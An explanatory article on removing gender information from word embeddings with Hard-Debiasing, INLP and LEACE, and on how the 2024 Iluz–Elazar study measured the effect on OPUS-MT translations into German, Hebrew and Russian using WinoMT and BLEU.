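# Yanai Elazar and co-authors on removing gender from word vectors and its effect on machine translation

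## Gender bias in word vectors and in translations

Machine translation systems make mistakes about people's gender, and the mistakes tend to follow stereotypes. For example, a female doctor in an English text may become a man in the German translation. One suspected source is the word vectors, or embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words. These vectors pick up gender stereotypes from the training text, and since 2016 researchers have proposed methods for removing gender information from them. Iluz, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks*, asked whether such removal makes a model's translations less stereotyped. They found that it can help, but that the result depends on the method, where in the model it is applied, which words are changed and the target language.

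### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

In the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure", only the pronoun "her" indicates the doctor's gender, because the English noun "doctor" is the same for men and women. "Her" can't refer to the nurse, who would have to help "herself". German uses "der Arzt" for a male doctor and "die Ärztin" for a female one, so a translator has to settle the doctor's gender in the first word. A careful human reads on to "her" and writes "die Ärztin". A system that relies on how often doctors are men in its training text may write "der Arzt", and German readers then take "her" to mean somebody else.

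The difficulty arises because languages mark gender differently. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2021), a survey of the field by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, sorts languages into three groups. Finnish and Turkish hardly mark gender at all. English marks it mostly on pronouns, with a few pairs such as "actor" and "actress". Spanish and Arabic give nouns a gender, which articles, adjectives and verbs may have to match; German, Hebrew and Russian nouns also have a gender. The survey also describes practical harms. A woman who machine-translates her own biography has to spend time correcting masculine forms, and readers of a translated page about a female scientist may not suspect an error, because the text is fluent.

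The doctor sentence can reveal bias in two places. Inside the model, the vector for "nurse" may lie close to those for other stereotypically female occupations such as "receptionist", while "doctor" lies closer to "CEO". Stereotyped associations like these in the model's internal vectors are called intrinsic bias. In the output, the model may use the masculine "der Arzt" for a doctor whom the sentence refers to as "her". This is an example of extrinsic bias, which is stereotyped behaviour on a task that people use the model for. Intrinsic debiasing changes the vectors so that they carry less information about gender. Researchers hope that this will also improve the translations, but Iluz and colleagues note that the two kinds of bias do not necessarily go together, and that debiasing methods had mostly been tested on the vectors alone.

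### How a sentence passes through a translation model

Before a translation model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, describe one common method, byte pair encoding, which splits rare words into pieces that occur more often. In the 2024 paper's illustration, "nurse" is a single token while "doctor" is split into "doc" and "tor". Iluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, observed that tokenizers tend to split female and non-stereotypical forms of profession names, such as the Spanish "doctora". A word split into several tokens has no single vector, which makes it hard to apply methods designed to edit the vectors of whole words.

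The model looks up each token in an embedding table, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The models in question have two halves. An encoder processes the source sentence, and a decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Between them they use three embedding tables:

1. The encoder input table turns the English tokens into vectors. The encoder's layers then mix these vectors, so that the representation of "doctor" can take in information from "her".
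2. The decoder input table turns the German tokens written so far into vectors, which the decoder combines with what it receives from the encoder.
3. The decoder output table turns the decoder's result back into a choice of token.

The last step is simple enough to write out. Let g be the vector that the decoder has computed at a given moment, and let V(x) be the row of the output table for token x. The model scores every token by the product V(x) · g, that is, by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. It then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

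p(x) = exp(V(x) · g) / Σ exp(V(k) · g), where the sum runs over all tokens k in the vocabulary.

Dividing one probability by another shows what decides the doctor's gender at the first word:

p("Die") / p("Der") = exp((V("Die") − V("Der")) · g).

The difference between the two rows of the output table matters here, and so does whether g contains the information that the doctor is a woman. That information has to come from "her" through the encoder.

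Removing gender from word vectors could therefore help or harm translation. If the vector for "doctor" leans towards the masculine, removing the lean should give "her" more influence over the result. But the model also needs gender information to translate correctly. Removing it from the vector for "her" would remove the evidence of the doctor's gender, and removing it from the output rows of a masculine and a feminine form may leave the model unable to tell them apart. So it is not obvious in advance which table to edit, or which words in it.

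Some models use one table in two or three of these places. Press and Wolf did this with an English–French model and cut it from 168 million parameters to 80 million without reducing translation quality. When all three places share a table, an edit to it affects all three unless one first makes separate copies. Iluz and colleagues treat the tables as three places where one can intervene.

### Measuring gender with WinoMT

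Measuring extrinsic bias requires sentences in which the correct gender is known. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a set of 3,888 such sentences that combines two English test sets. Both were built for coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to.

The larger set, WinoBias, contains 3,168 sentences, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) wrote for *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence has a pronoun and two occupations, drawn from a list of 40. Some sentences require knowledge of the world to work out whom the pronoun refers to, while others can be resolved from the grammar alone. The remaining 720 sentences are the Winogender set, from a paper by Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. They wrote two sentence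 templates for each of 60 occupations and filled each template with two versions of the other person ("the passenger" or "someone") and three pronouns (she, he, they). They tested all 720 sentences on online workers, whose answers matched the intended ones 94.9% of the time, so people find these sentences easy.

In an anti-stereotypical sentence, the person's gender goes against the stereotype of their profession. Zhao and colleagues took the stereotypes from US labour statistics, so if most people in an occupation are men, a woman in it counts as anti-stereotypical, and vice versa. In their figures, women were 90% of nurses and 38% of physicians. This definition is objective but a little crude when the majority is small. Women were 48% of salespeople and 61% of accountants, so a saleswoman and a male accountant both count as anti-stereotypical, though most readers probably wouldn't see them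 that way. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2020) divides WinoMT into 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences, 1,584 pro-stereotypical ones and 720 neutral ones. Iluz and colleagues used the anti-stereotypical set. One of their examples is a lawyer who looked into accusations against a cashier "because she needed to understand the case".

Scoring is automatic. After a system translates the sentences, a second program aligns each translation with its source to find, for example, which German word translates "the doctor". Language-specific tools then identify the gender from that word's form or its article, and the gender counts as correct if it matches the English pronoun. Gender accuracy is the share of test sentences with the correct gender. The other person's gender is not scored, so "Krankenschwester" (a female nurse) is not an error in the doctor example, since the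 English leaves the nurse's gender open.

Stanovsky and colleagues tried the test on four commercial systems and two academic ones, in eight target languages. These are the commercial systems' accuracies, in per cent over the whole of WinoMT, for the three languages that the 2024 paper later used:

| System (2019) | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 59.4 | 53.7 | 37.7 |
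| Microsoft Translator | 74.1 | 48.1 | 36.8 |
| Amazon Translate | 62.4 | 50.5 | 39.7 |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6 | 46.6 | 37.3 |

Of the 3,888 sentences, 1,826 have a male answer, so a system that translated everybody as male would score 47%. Most of the Hebrew results are close to that, and the Russian ones are below it.

However, accuracy alone can mislead. Stanovsky and colleagues also computed the gap between performance on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Microsoft's German system had the best accuracy in the table and was equally accurate for men and women overall, yet its stereotype gap was 30.2 points, more than twice Google's 12.5. SYSTRAN's Arabic system had a stereotype gap of only 5.3 points, but was far less accurate for women than for men, whatever the profession. A score near 50% on the anti-stereotypical set doesn't show that a system uses the pronoun to determine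 gender. A system that always followed the stereotype would score zero on that set, but one that made everybody male would score about half, because 20 of the 40 occupations have a male majority and 20 have a female one.

A small experiment in the 2019 paper suggests how much the systems relied on associations between words. The authors put "pretty" before every female person and "handsome" before every male one, although the pronouns already indicated gender. Google Translate's accuracy rose by 10.4 points in Spanish and 11.2 in Russian. In one Spanish translation, a baker referred to as "she" changed from "el panadero" to "la panadera".

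Native speakers checked a sample from every system and language. The automatic score matched 87% of their annotations on average, and they agreed with one another on 90%. Some of the scoring errors come from the languages themselves. Hebrew spells the male and female words for "baker" identically unless the writer adds vowel marks, and the Spanish "sastre" (tailor) has no feminine form. The test sentences are also artificial, and Stanovsky and colleagues warn that a developer could easily tune a system to them. Rudinger and colleagues caution that the sentences they contributed can demonstrate bias in a system but cannot prove its absence, which is true of the other sentences too.

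### Measuring translation quality with BLEU

Iluz and colleagues also measured translation quality, since a method that corrected the doctor's gender but ruined the rest of the sentence would be useless. They used BLEU, which scores a translation by how many words and short word sequences it shares with a human translation. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out that BLEU can't be computed on WinoMT because it contains no human translations. The quality scores therefore have to come from other texts.

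BLEU detects general damage to a translation much better than it detects a wrong gender. Suppose the human translation reads "Die Ärztin bat die Krankenschwester, ihr bei dem Eingriff zu helfen" and the machine writes "Der Arzt" in place of "Die Ärztin". Nine of the eleven words still match, though the doctor has changed from a woman to a man. A good paraphrase could easily score lower. A steady BLEU score after debiasing is thus evidence that the model still translates about as well as before, but it provides almost no information about bias.

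### The authors and the 2018 study

Bar Iluz, the first of the paper's four authors, had studied how tokenizers treat gendered profession names, and Gabriel Stanovsky had led the work on WinoMT. Asaf Yehudai, with Cattan and colleagues (2023), had found that systems built for coreference in a single language resolve pronouns much better than translation models do. This limits what any change to word vectors can achieve, since a model that fails to connect "her" with the doctor has no sound basis for choosing "Ärztin". Iluz, Yehudai and Stanovsky were at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Stanovsky was also at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, where Yanai Elazar worked while holding a post at the University of Washington. Elazar is now an assistant professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel and works on interpretability, tracing models' behaviour to their training data, and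 evaluating generative models.

Elazar came to the question through the problem of removal. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, studied models that classify Twitter messages, for instance as positive or negative in mood. An encoder h turns a message x into a vector, and a classifier c predicts the label y from it. Such vectors also turned out to carry information about the writer's race, gender and age. The standard remedy was adversarial training. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the protected attribute z from the vector, while the encoder learns to make it fail. In terms of the prediction error L, training adjusts h and c to make

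L(c(h(x)), y) − L(adv(h(x)), z)

as small as possible: a low error on the task, a high one for the adversary.

In the experiment on mood and race, adversarial training seemed to work, because the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data. It recovered race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% on messages not used in the adversarial training. In a related task, adversarial training lowered the recovery rate for gender only from 60.1% to 58.5%. Using larger adversaries, or several at once, reduced the leakage in some settings but never eliminated it. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that one should not trust the adversary's score without an independent check.

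They also tested which part of the encoder leaked information about race. They joined the embedding table from an encoder that leaked a great deal to the later layers of one that leaked little, then did the reverse. A new classifier recovered race 59.3% of the time with the leaky table and 67.8% with the leaky layers, so most of the information came through the layers. The comparison with translation is loose because a small network for tweets is very different from a translation model, but the result is relevant to the 2024 study, in which Iluz and colleagues edited only the embedding tables and left the layers between them for later work.

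In 2020 Shauli Ravfogel (first author), Elazar, Goldberg and two colleagues published Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear gender classifier and removes the direction it uses. In *Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, Ravfogel and Elazar describe the method as a special case of adversarial removal with a linear adversary, where a fixed projection replaces the often unstable training.

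## How INLP and two other methods remove gender from word vectors

The 2024 experiment used three methods: Hard-Debiasing (2016), INLP (2020) and LEACE (2023). Each computes an edit from example words and can then apply it to any vector without retraining the model. Hard-Debiasing relies on hand-picked word pairs, INLP on classifiers trained to predict gender, and LEACE on averages and covariances. In the translation test, Iluz and colleagues got the largest gain in gender accuracy from LEACE.

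### Hard-Debiasing

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied word vectors of 300 numbers each, trained on Google News. Differences between such vectors often correspond to relationships. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", and also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

The method starts from ten pairs, including she/he, woman/man, Mary/John and daughter/son. The ten differences are not quite parallel, partly because words like "man" have other uses ("man the station"). Principal component analysis finds the one direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. Call it g, a vector of length 1. The gender component of a word with vector v is then v · g, and the method removes it from words that ought to be neutral:

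v_new = (v − (v · g)g) / ‖v − (v · g)g‖

The division restores the vector to length 1. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 of these by hand using a dictionary, and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of three million words. A further step makes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except for opposite gender components, so "babysit" is equally close to both.

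Iluz and colleagues call Hard-Debiasing non-linear and attribute this to the principal component analysis. That is a little misleading, since subtracting the gender component is linear, while the rescaling is non-linear.

The method worked by the authors' own measure. They generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked crowd workers to judge them. The share that most workers considered stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to..." with "nurse", and the edited ones completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

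However, the measure and the method used the same definition of bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender elsewhere in the edited vectors. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, leaving out words gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a non-linear classifier on 1,000 biased words, and it predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25% before debiasing.

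Removing one direction out of 300 leaves most distances between words nearly unchanged. After debiasing, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such associations, which they called indirect bias, and reported some improvement on examples. Gonen and Goldberg showed how much of this bias remained after debiasing.

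### How INLP works

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg were also among the authors of INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. Instead of assuming where the gender information is, INLP searches for it with linear classifiers. Such a classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and decides by the total. The procedure for two genders is as follows:

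1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Let w be its weights.
2. Project every vector onto the nullspace of w, which is the set of all vectors x for which w · x = 0. The classifier now gets the same total for every word and is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. It has to use a different direction, because the first one is gone.
4. Repeat until no new classifier beats chance, then combine the projections into one matrix that can edit any vector.

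If w has length 1, the projection matrix is P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Applying it gives

Px = x − (w · x)w.

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the classifier's total is w · x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2w = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose total is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The vector (1.4, 0.2), whose total was 1, also lands on (0.8, −0.6). The two vectors differed only along w, so the projection makes them identical. In two dimensions a single round leaves only a line, but vectors with hundreds of dimensions can lose many directions and still carry a lot of information.

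Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the training, each new w is at right angles to the earlier ones, so later rounds do not undo earlier ones. They also proved that one projection changes the distance between two words by no more than the difference between their gender components. Two words that lean equally towards the masculine therefore stay the same distance apart.

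INLP needs many rounds, evidently because the vectors contain many gender cues that people would not think to list. In their blog post, Ravfogel and Elazar report that a classifier still identified gender with 98.7% accuracy after they removed the directions he/she, John/Mary and father/mother. Removing just the first direction that INLP learned lowered accuracy to 86%. The paper makes a fairer comparison, in which accuracy was 80.7% after removing ten hand-picked directions and 54.4% after removing ten learned ones.

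### The first tests of INLP

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They labelled 7,500 words as male-biased and 7,500 as female-biased by their position along the he/she direction, and added 7,500 neutral words. INLP therefore also started from "he" and "she", but it used them to label words and then removed every direction it could find that predicted the labels.

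After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared, with a score for the overlap between clusters and gender falling from 100% to 0.31%. But a small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected this, since INLP removes only what a linear classifier can use. A different non-linear classifier, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance.

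Much of the bias among neighbouring words remained too. For each profession, Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned male or female. The correlation between this count and the profession's original bias fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. They point out that the measure may exaggerate the remaining bias. "Chemist" belongs near other scientific words, and if those originally leaned male, "chemist" will count as biased however little gender information its vector still contains.

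INLP also brought the similarities between word vectors closer to human judgements of word similarity. On one test set, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) reproduced the INLP tests in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* and found that the improvement had little to do with gender. Removing 35 random directions instead raised the same score to 0.447 on average.

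Haghighatkhah and colleagues also proposed a simpler method, Mean Projection, which removes the direction from the average female-biased vector to the average male-biased one. A single projection brought a two-way linear classifier down to 50.6% accuracy, which took INLP 14 rounds. It also disturbed other words less, changing 8 of 120 nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words, while INLP changed 43. This is a strong argument against using more rounds than necessary, particularly in a translation model, which needs the other information in the vectors. The researchers caution that all these experiments were on English, and that such a projection may remove grammar along with the stereotypes in a language with grammatical gender, which German, Hebrew and Russian all have.

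### INLP on a practical task

The INLP paper tests the method on word vectors and also in a system that reads a short online biography and predicts which of 28 professions the person has. Other researchers had collected the biographies and shown that such systems make gendered mistakes. The measure of bias for each profession is the gap in true positive rates between men and women. For surgeons, this is the share of male surgeons whom the system correctly identifies as surgeons minus the same share for female surgeons. The 28 gaps are combined using the root mean square, so that gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out.

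Ravfogel and colleagues represented each biography in three ways: as a count of each word it contains, as a sum of FastText word vectors, and as a single vector from the language model BERT. They applied INLP to each representation and trained a linear classifier on the result.

| Representation | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2 | 80.1 | 0.203 | 0.124 |
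| FastText | 78.1 | 73.0 | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT | 80.9 | 75.2 | 0.184 | 0.095 |

INLP did fairly well on this test of extrinsic bias. With BERT, the gap nearly halved, while accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The correlation between the gap and the percentage of women in a profession also fell, from 0.883 to 0.470.

However, the test suited the method, because the profession classifier was linear and worked directly on the edited vectors, so it could not use gender information that only a non-linear classifier can use. The paper warns that INLP "is designed to be fed to a linear decoder" and does not protect against non-linear classifiers, that the result depends on representative training data, and that users still have to check for bias themselves. The blog post makes users responsible for not putting non-linear layers on top of the edited vectors, and says that INLP certainly does not remove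 all gender content. A translation model breaks this rule about layers when the edited vectors are in the encoder's input table, because all the encoder and decoder layers come after it. The decoder's output table comes closer to satisfying the rule, since the score V(x) · g is a weighted sum.

### LEACE

INLP has no formula for how many directions to remove, and it may remove more than it needs to. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph, Ravfogel and colleagues (2023) solved the problem exactly for linear classifiers in *LEACE*.

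Belrose and colleagues start from a theorem they proved. If the male-labelled and female-labelled vectors have the same average, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected error than one that ignores the vector and always gives the same answer. A linear classifier's average output is its output for the average vector, so it gives both groups the same output on average. The theorem holds for every convex measure of error, which includes the usual ones. They also proved the converse, that if no linear classifier can do better, the averages must be equal. The averages are equal exactly when the covariance between the vector and the gender label is zero.

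This turns the removal of gender into a well-defined optimisation problem. Let X be a random vector from the data, Z its gender label and r an edit of the form r(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b a fixed vector. LEACE chooses A and b to

minimise E[‖r(X) − X‖²] subject to Cov(r(X), Z) = 0.

The first part is the expected squared change to the vectors, and the condition requires that no linear trace of gender remain. The solution is

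r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]).

The symbols mean the following:

- E[X] is the average vector in the data.
- W is the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, without correlations. It is computed as W = (Σ_XX^½)⁺, where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the vectors.
- The sign ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that exists even when the ordinary one doesn't. W⁺ reverses the whitening.
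- P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, where Σ_XZ contains the covariances between the vector's numbers and the label. This is the part of the whitened space that correlates with gender. With two genders it is a single direction.

Read from right to left, the LEACE formula centres the vector x, whitens it, picks out the part that correlates with gender, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from x.

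The whitening makes the edit smaller. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have one label, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the other. The groups' averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so only the second number helps to predict the label. An ordinary projection would set the second number to zero, which moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. But the first number helps to predict the second, so LEACE replaces the second with a copy of the first. The points become (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both groups then average (0, 0), and the mean squared distance is only 1.

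Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP by repeating a 2021 experiment, led by Elazar, that removed information about parts of speech from BERT's vectors. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still identify parts of speech better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and left nothing for a linear classifier to use. Iluz and colleagues describe INLP as hiding gender from one specific linear classifier, which is true of a single round. The full procedure is meant to hide it from every linear classifier, but it lacks LEACE's proof that it has succeeded.

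### The limits of LEACE's guarantee

LEACE's guarantee is exact for the data used to compute the edit, but He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it does not automatically hold for new data, whose averages may differ slightly.

LEACE also does not protect against non-linear classifiers. Suppose half the male-biased words are at −1 along some direction and half are at 1, while all the female-biased words are at 0. Both groups average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a classifier that squares each word's value separates them perfectly. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, called non-linear removal "largely an open problem", and their method can use LEACE as its first step. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless its users know in detail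 how the data was generated.

Gender can also remain readable within a subgroup, because equal averages over all biographies do not imply equal averages among the nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, and in the biography test they trained each of INLP's classifiers on a single, randomly chosen profession. Standard LEACE does not use task labels. When a task label and a protected attribute are associated, as profession and gender are, He and colleagues proved that an edit cannot block linear prediction of the attribute both overall and within each task label without destroying all linear information about the task.

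This may explain an awkward result in Belrose and colleagues' biography test of LEACE. With BERT vectors, LEACE reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158.

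## The 2024 test on translation into German, Hebrew and Russian

In the biography tests, a single linear classifier used the edited vectors. A translation model has many layers and three embedding tables, and Iluz and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on which table is edited. On average over three languages, applying LEACE to either of the decoder's tables raised gender accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, but applying it to the encoder's input table lowered accuracy by 4.7 points.

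### The design

Iluz and colleagues used OPUS-MT, an open-source translation system trained on web text, with six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. They did not retrain it. They edited vectors in its embedding tables, translated the test sentences again and compared the results with those of the original model. They varied four things:

- the method (Hard-Debiasing, INLP or LEACE);
- the embedding table (encoder input, decoder input or decoder output);
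- the words (every token in the vocabulary, every profession on the WinoBias list, or only those professions that are single tokens);
- the target language (German, Hebrew or Russian).

This makes 81 combinations. The paper has two main results tables, one with averages over the three languages and one with the best result for each language. The authors also tried editing several embedding tables at once and report that this did not change their findings.

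The decoder's tables contain target-language words, so English pairs such as she/he are useless there. Native speakers translated the ten pairs from Hard-Debiasing and replaced names like Mary and John with names common in their language.

The authors tested translation on the 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences from WinoMT, so one percentage point is about 16 sentences. They measured BLEU on 3,003 news sentences for German, 1,997 for Russian, and 1,000 sentences from TED talks for Hebrew.

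Before any editing, gender accuracy was 57.7% in German, 45.6% in Hebrew and 41.0% in Russian, an average of 48.1%. Hebrew and Russian started below the roughly 50% that a system would get by translating everybody as male.

### Results for each embedding table

These are the average gender accuracies over the three languages, in per cent:

| Table edited | Hard-Debiasing | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
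| None | 48.1 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Encoder input | 49.6 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Decoder input | 48.0 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Decoder output | 48.0 | 50.7 | 53.8 |

INLP and LEACE helped when applied in the decoder but hurt when applied at the encoder input. Hard-Debiasing helped a little at the encoder input and made almost no difference elsewhere. LEACE's gain of 5.7 points means about 90 more correct sentences per language, and INLP's best gain of 2.6 points means about 41 more.

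Iluz and colleagues suggest that INLP and LEACE work best at the decoder output because both methods are linear and no non-linear layers come after the vectors edited there. INLP's inventors likewise warned against putting such layers after the edited vectors. But the experiment did not test this explanation, and some of the results do not fit it well.

LEACE did exactly as well at the decoder input, before all six decoder layers, as at the output. INLP did only 0.7 points worse at the input than at the output. The big difference is between the encoder, whose table contains English words like "doctor", and the decoder, whose tables contain gendered forms like "Arzt" and "Ärztin". Because the language changes along with the position in the model, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the layers. Edits between the layers might separate them.

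The explanation also does not account for the losses at the encoder input. If later layers had simply recovered the gender information that INLP hid from linear classifiers, accuracy should have stayed near 48.1%, but it fell by 4.9 points. The edit probably removed or distorted something the model uses, though the paper does not identify what.

For Hard-Debiasing, the authors point to the principal component analysis, although only the rescaling step is non-linear. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, built a truly non-linear version and concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias in word vectors well. According to *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), their version did not improve on the linear one. The rescaling may still explain why Hard-Debiasing behaves differently, but it does not remove information that later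 layers could use, so it is unclear why it would help at the encoder input. Leaving the rescaling out, or adding it to INLP and LEACE, would test this explanation.

### The cost in translation quality

Iluz and colleagues report the changes in BLEU in a chart and in words. Hard-Debiasing and LEACE lowered BLEU slightly. INLP improved gender accuracy but made the translations worse. They conclude that INLP removes information the model needs for translation, whereas LEACE makes the smallest edit that achieves its aim.

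In earlier work on word vectors, Haghighatkhah and colleagues observed that most of INLP's effects appear after linear classifiers can no longer detect gender. Fewer rounds of INLP might therefore have reduced translation quality less, but the 2024 paper does not give the number of rounds.

BLEU may also miss some of the damage when the edit covers only professions. An edit at the encoder input can then affect only sentences that contain one of those professions, and most sentences in news reports and talks probably don't. An edit at the decoder output can affect any sentence, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary at every step.

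### Words and tokens

Editing every token garbled the translations, and the authors left those results out because a gender score is meaningless for garbled text. Editing only professions avoided this. The next table gives gender accuracy in per cent for the best combination of method and embedding table in each language. It covers only two methods, INLP and Hard-Debiasing. The last row gives the share of professions that are single tokens.

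| Words edited | German | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
| All listed professions | 60.9 | 48.3 | 41.0 |
| Single-token professions only | 61.9 | 48.4 | 41.2 |
| Share that are single tokens | 83 | 65 | 59 |

Iluz and colleagues conclude that it is best to edit only single-token professions. They suggest this is because the pieces of a word do not carry the same gender information as the whole. The methods learn how vectors encode gender from whole words such as "she" and "he". Neither "doc" nor "tor" means "doctor" by itself, so the model has to combine them in its layers to form the meaning. Editing the vector for "tor" also changes every other word that contains this token.

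The evidence for this conclusion comes mostly from German, where leaving out the split professions added 1.0 point, or about 16 sentences. In Hebrew it added 0.1 points and in Russian 0.2, which is only two or three sentences. The paper contains no significance test for this comparison.

The authors also use tokens to explain the differences between languages. Russian nouns have many case endings, so each form of a word is rarer and the tokenizer keeps fewer of them whole, which leaves the methods fewer single-token professions to edit. The order of the languages fits this explanation, since German has the largest share of single-token professions and the largest gain, and Russian has the smallest of both. The sizes of the differences fit less well. From German to Hebrew the share falls by 18 points and the gain by 1.4, while from Hebrew to Russian the share falls by only 6 points and the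 gain by 2.6. Three languages are also too few to rule out other causes.

It is also unclear which words the percentages cover. Hard-Debiasing worked best at the encoder input, where an edit changes English words, so Russian case endings could matter only indirectly. If the percentages refer to target-language words, they are very unlikely to cover masculine and feminine forms equally, at least in German. A 2023 tokenizer study by Iluz and colleagues found that OPUS-MT kept only a small portion of feminine profession names whole.

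### The 2023 study of tokenizers

The 2023 study gives reasons to be cautious about the role of tokens. Iluz and colleagues collected masculine and feminine translations of 40 professions from native speakers of German, Spanish and Hebrew, and counted the tokens in each. When the anti-stereotypical form had more extra tokens, OPUS-MT tended to translate it less accurately relative to the stereotypical form. The correlations were −0.37 in German and Spanish and −0.41 in Hebrew.

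But rare words are split into more tokens, and models translate them less accurately. In a sample of about a million sentences per language from the collection used to train OPUS-MT, masculine profession names in German were nearly ten times as common as feminine ones. Once Iluz and colleagues took frequency into account, the number of tokens was no longer significantly related to accuracy in any of the three languages (p = 0.78 for German, 0.62 for Spanish and 0.39 for Hebrew). With only 45 to 67 word pairs per language, the study could have missed a small effect.

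They also trained only the embedding vectors further, on sentences of the form "He/She is the [profession]" with equal numbers of men and women. In one version, they first added all the profession names to the vocabulary as whole tokens. The further training improved gender accuracy. Adding the tokens brought little extra benefit in German and lowered the BLEU score there by more than two points. In Hebrew, it made the measures of bias worse.

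None of this directly contradicts the 2024 account. Splitting a word could make its vectors harder to edit even if it does not cause the bias. But the single-token professions are also the common ones, which the model has seen more often in training. The 2024 experiment did not control for frequency, so edits may simply work better on common words.

Russian may have a different problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) examines repeated translations of a few WinoMT sentences by OPUS-MT and by a debiased version of it. Neither model produced any feminine forms in Russian, even where the English clearly referred to a woman. If the Russian model translates nearly everyone as male, removing stereotypes from the names of professions will not help much.

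### The human check of Hebrew translations

Automatic scoring makes mistakes, so Iluz and colleagues checked one configuration by hand. They chose Hard-Debiasing of single-token professions at the encoder input, with Hebrew as the target language. The edit had changed 184 of the 1,584 translations. It corrected the gender of the profession in question in 32% of these, made a correct gender wrong in 3%, and left the gender unchanged in 65%.

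That is about 59 corrections and 6 new errors, a net gain of about 53 sentences or 3.3 percentage points. The imbalance is much too large to be chance. The net gain also agrees fairly well with the automatic scores, in which the best Hebrew gain was 2.8 points. The authors compare their 32% with 26% from the automatic measure on the same configuration.

In 23% of the sentences where the scored profession kept its gender, the other person's gender changed. In "The salesperson talked to the auditor because she was worried about the audit", the auditor changed from a man to a woman. The authors rightly do not count this as an error, because the English does not give the auditor's gender. They take it as a sign that the method affects more professions than the score reflects. It could also mean that the edited model uses feminine forms more often, whether or not the sentence calls for them.

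The check is good evidence that this edit improved the Hebrew translations of these sentences. It does not cover INLP or LEACE, so only automatic scoring supports the largest gains in the paper.

### Significance tests and missing comparisons

Iluz and colleagues describe all their results as statistically significant under McNemar's test. The test compares the number of sentences that are correct only before the edit with the number that are correct only after it, and checks whether the two differ by more than chance would explain. It detects a difference in either direction, so a significant result can mean that the edit did harm.

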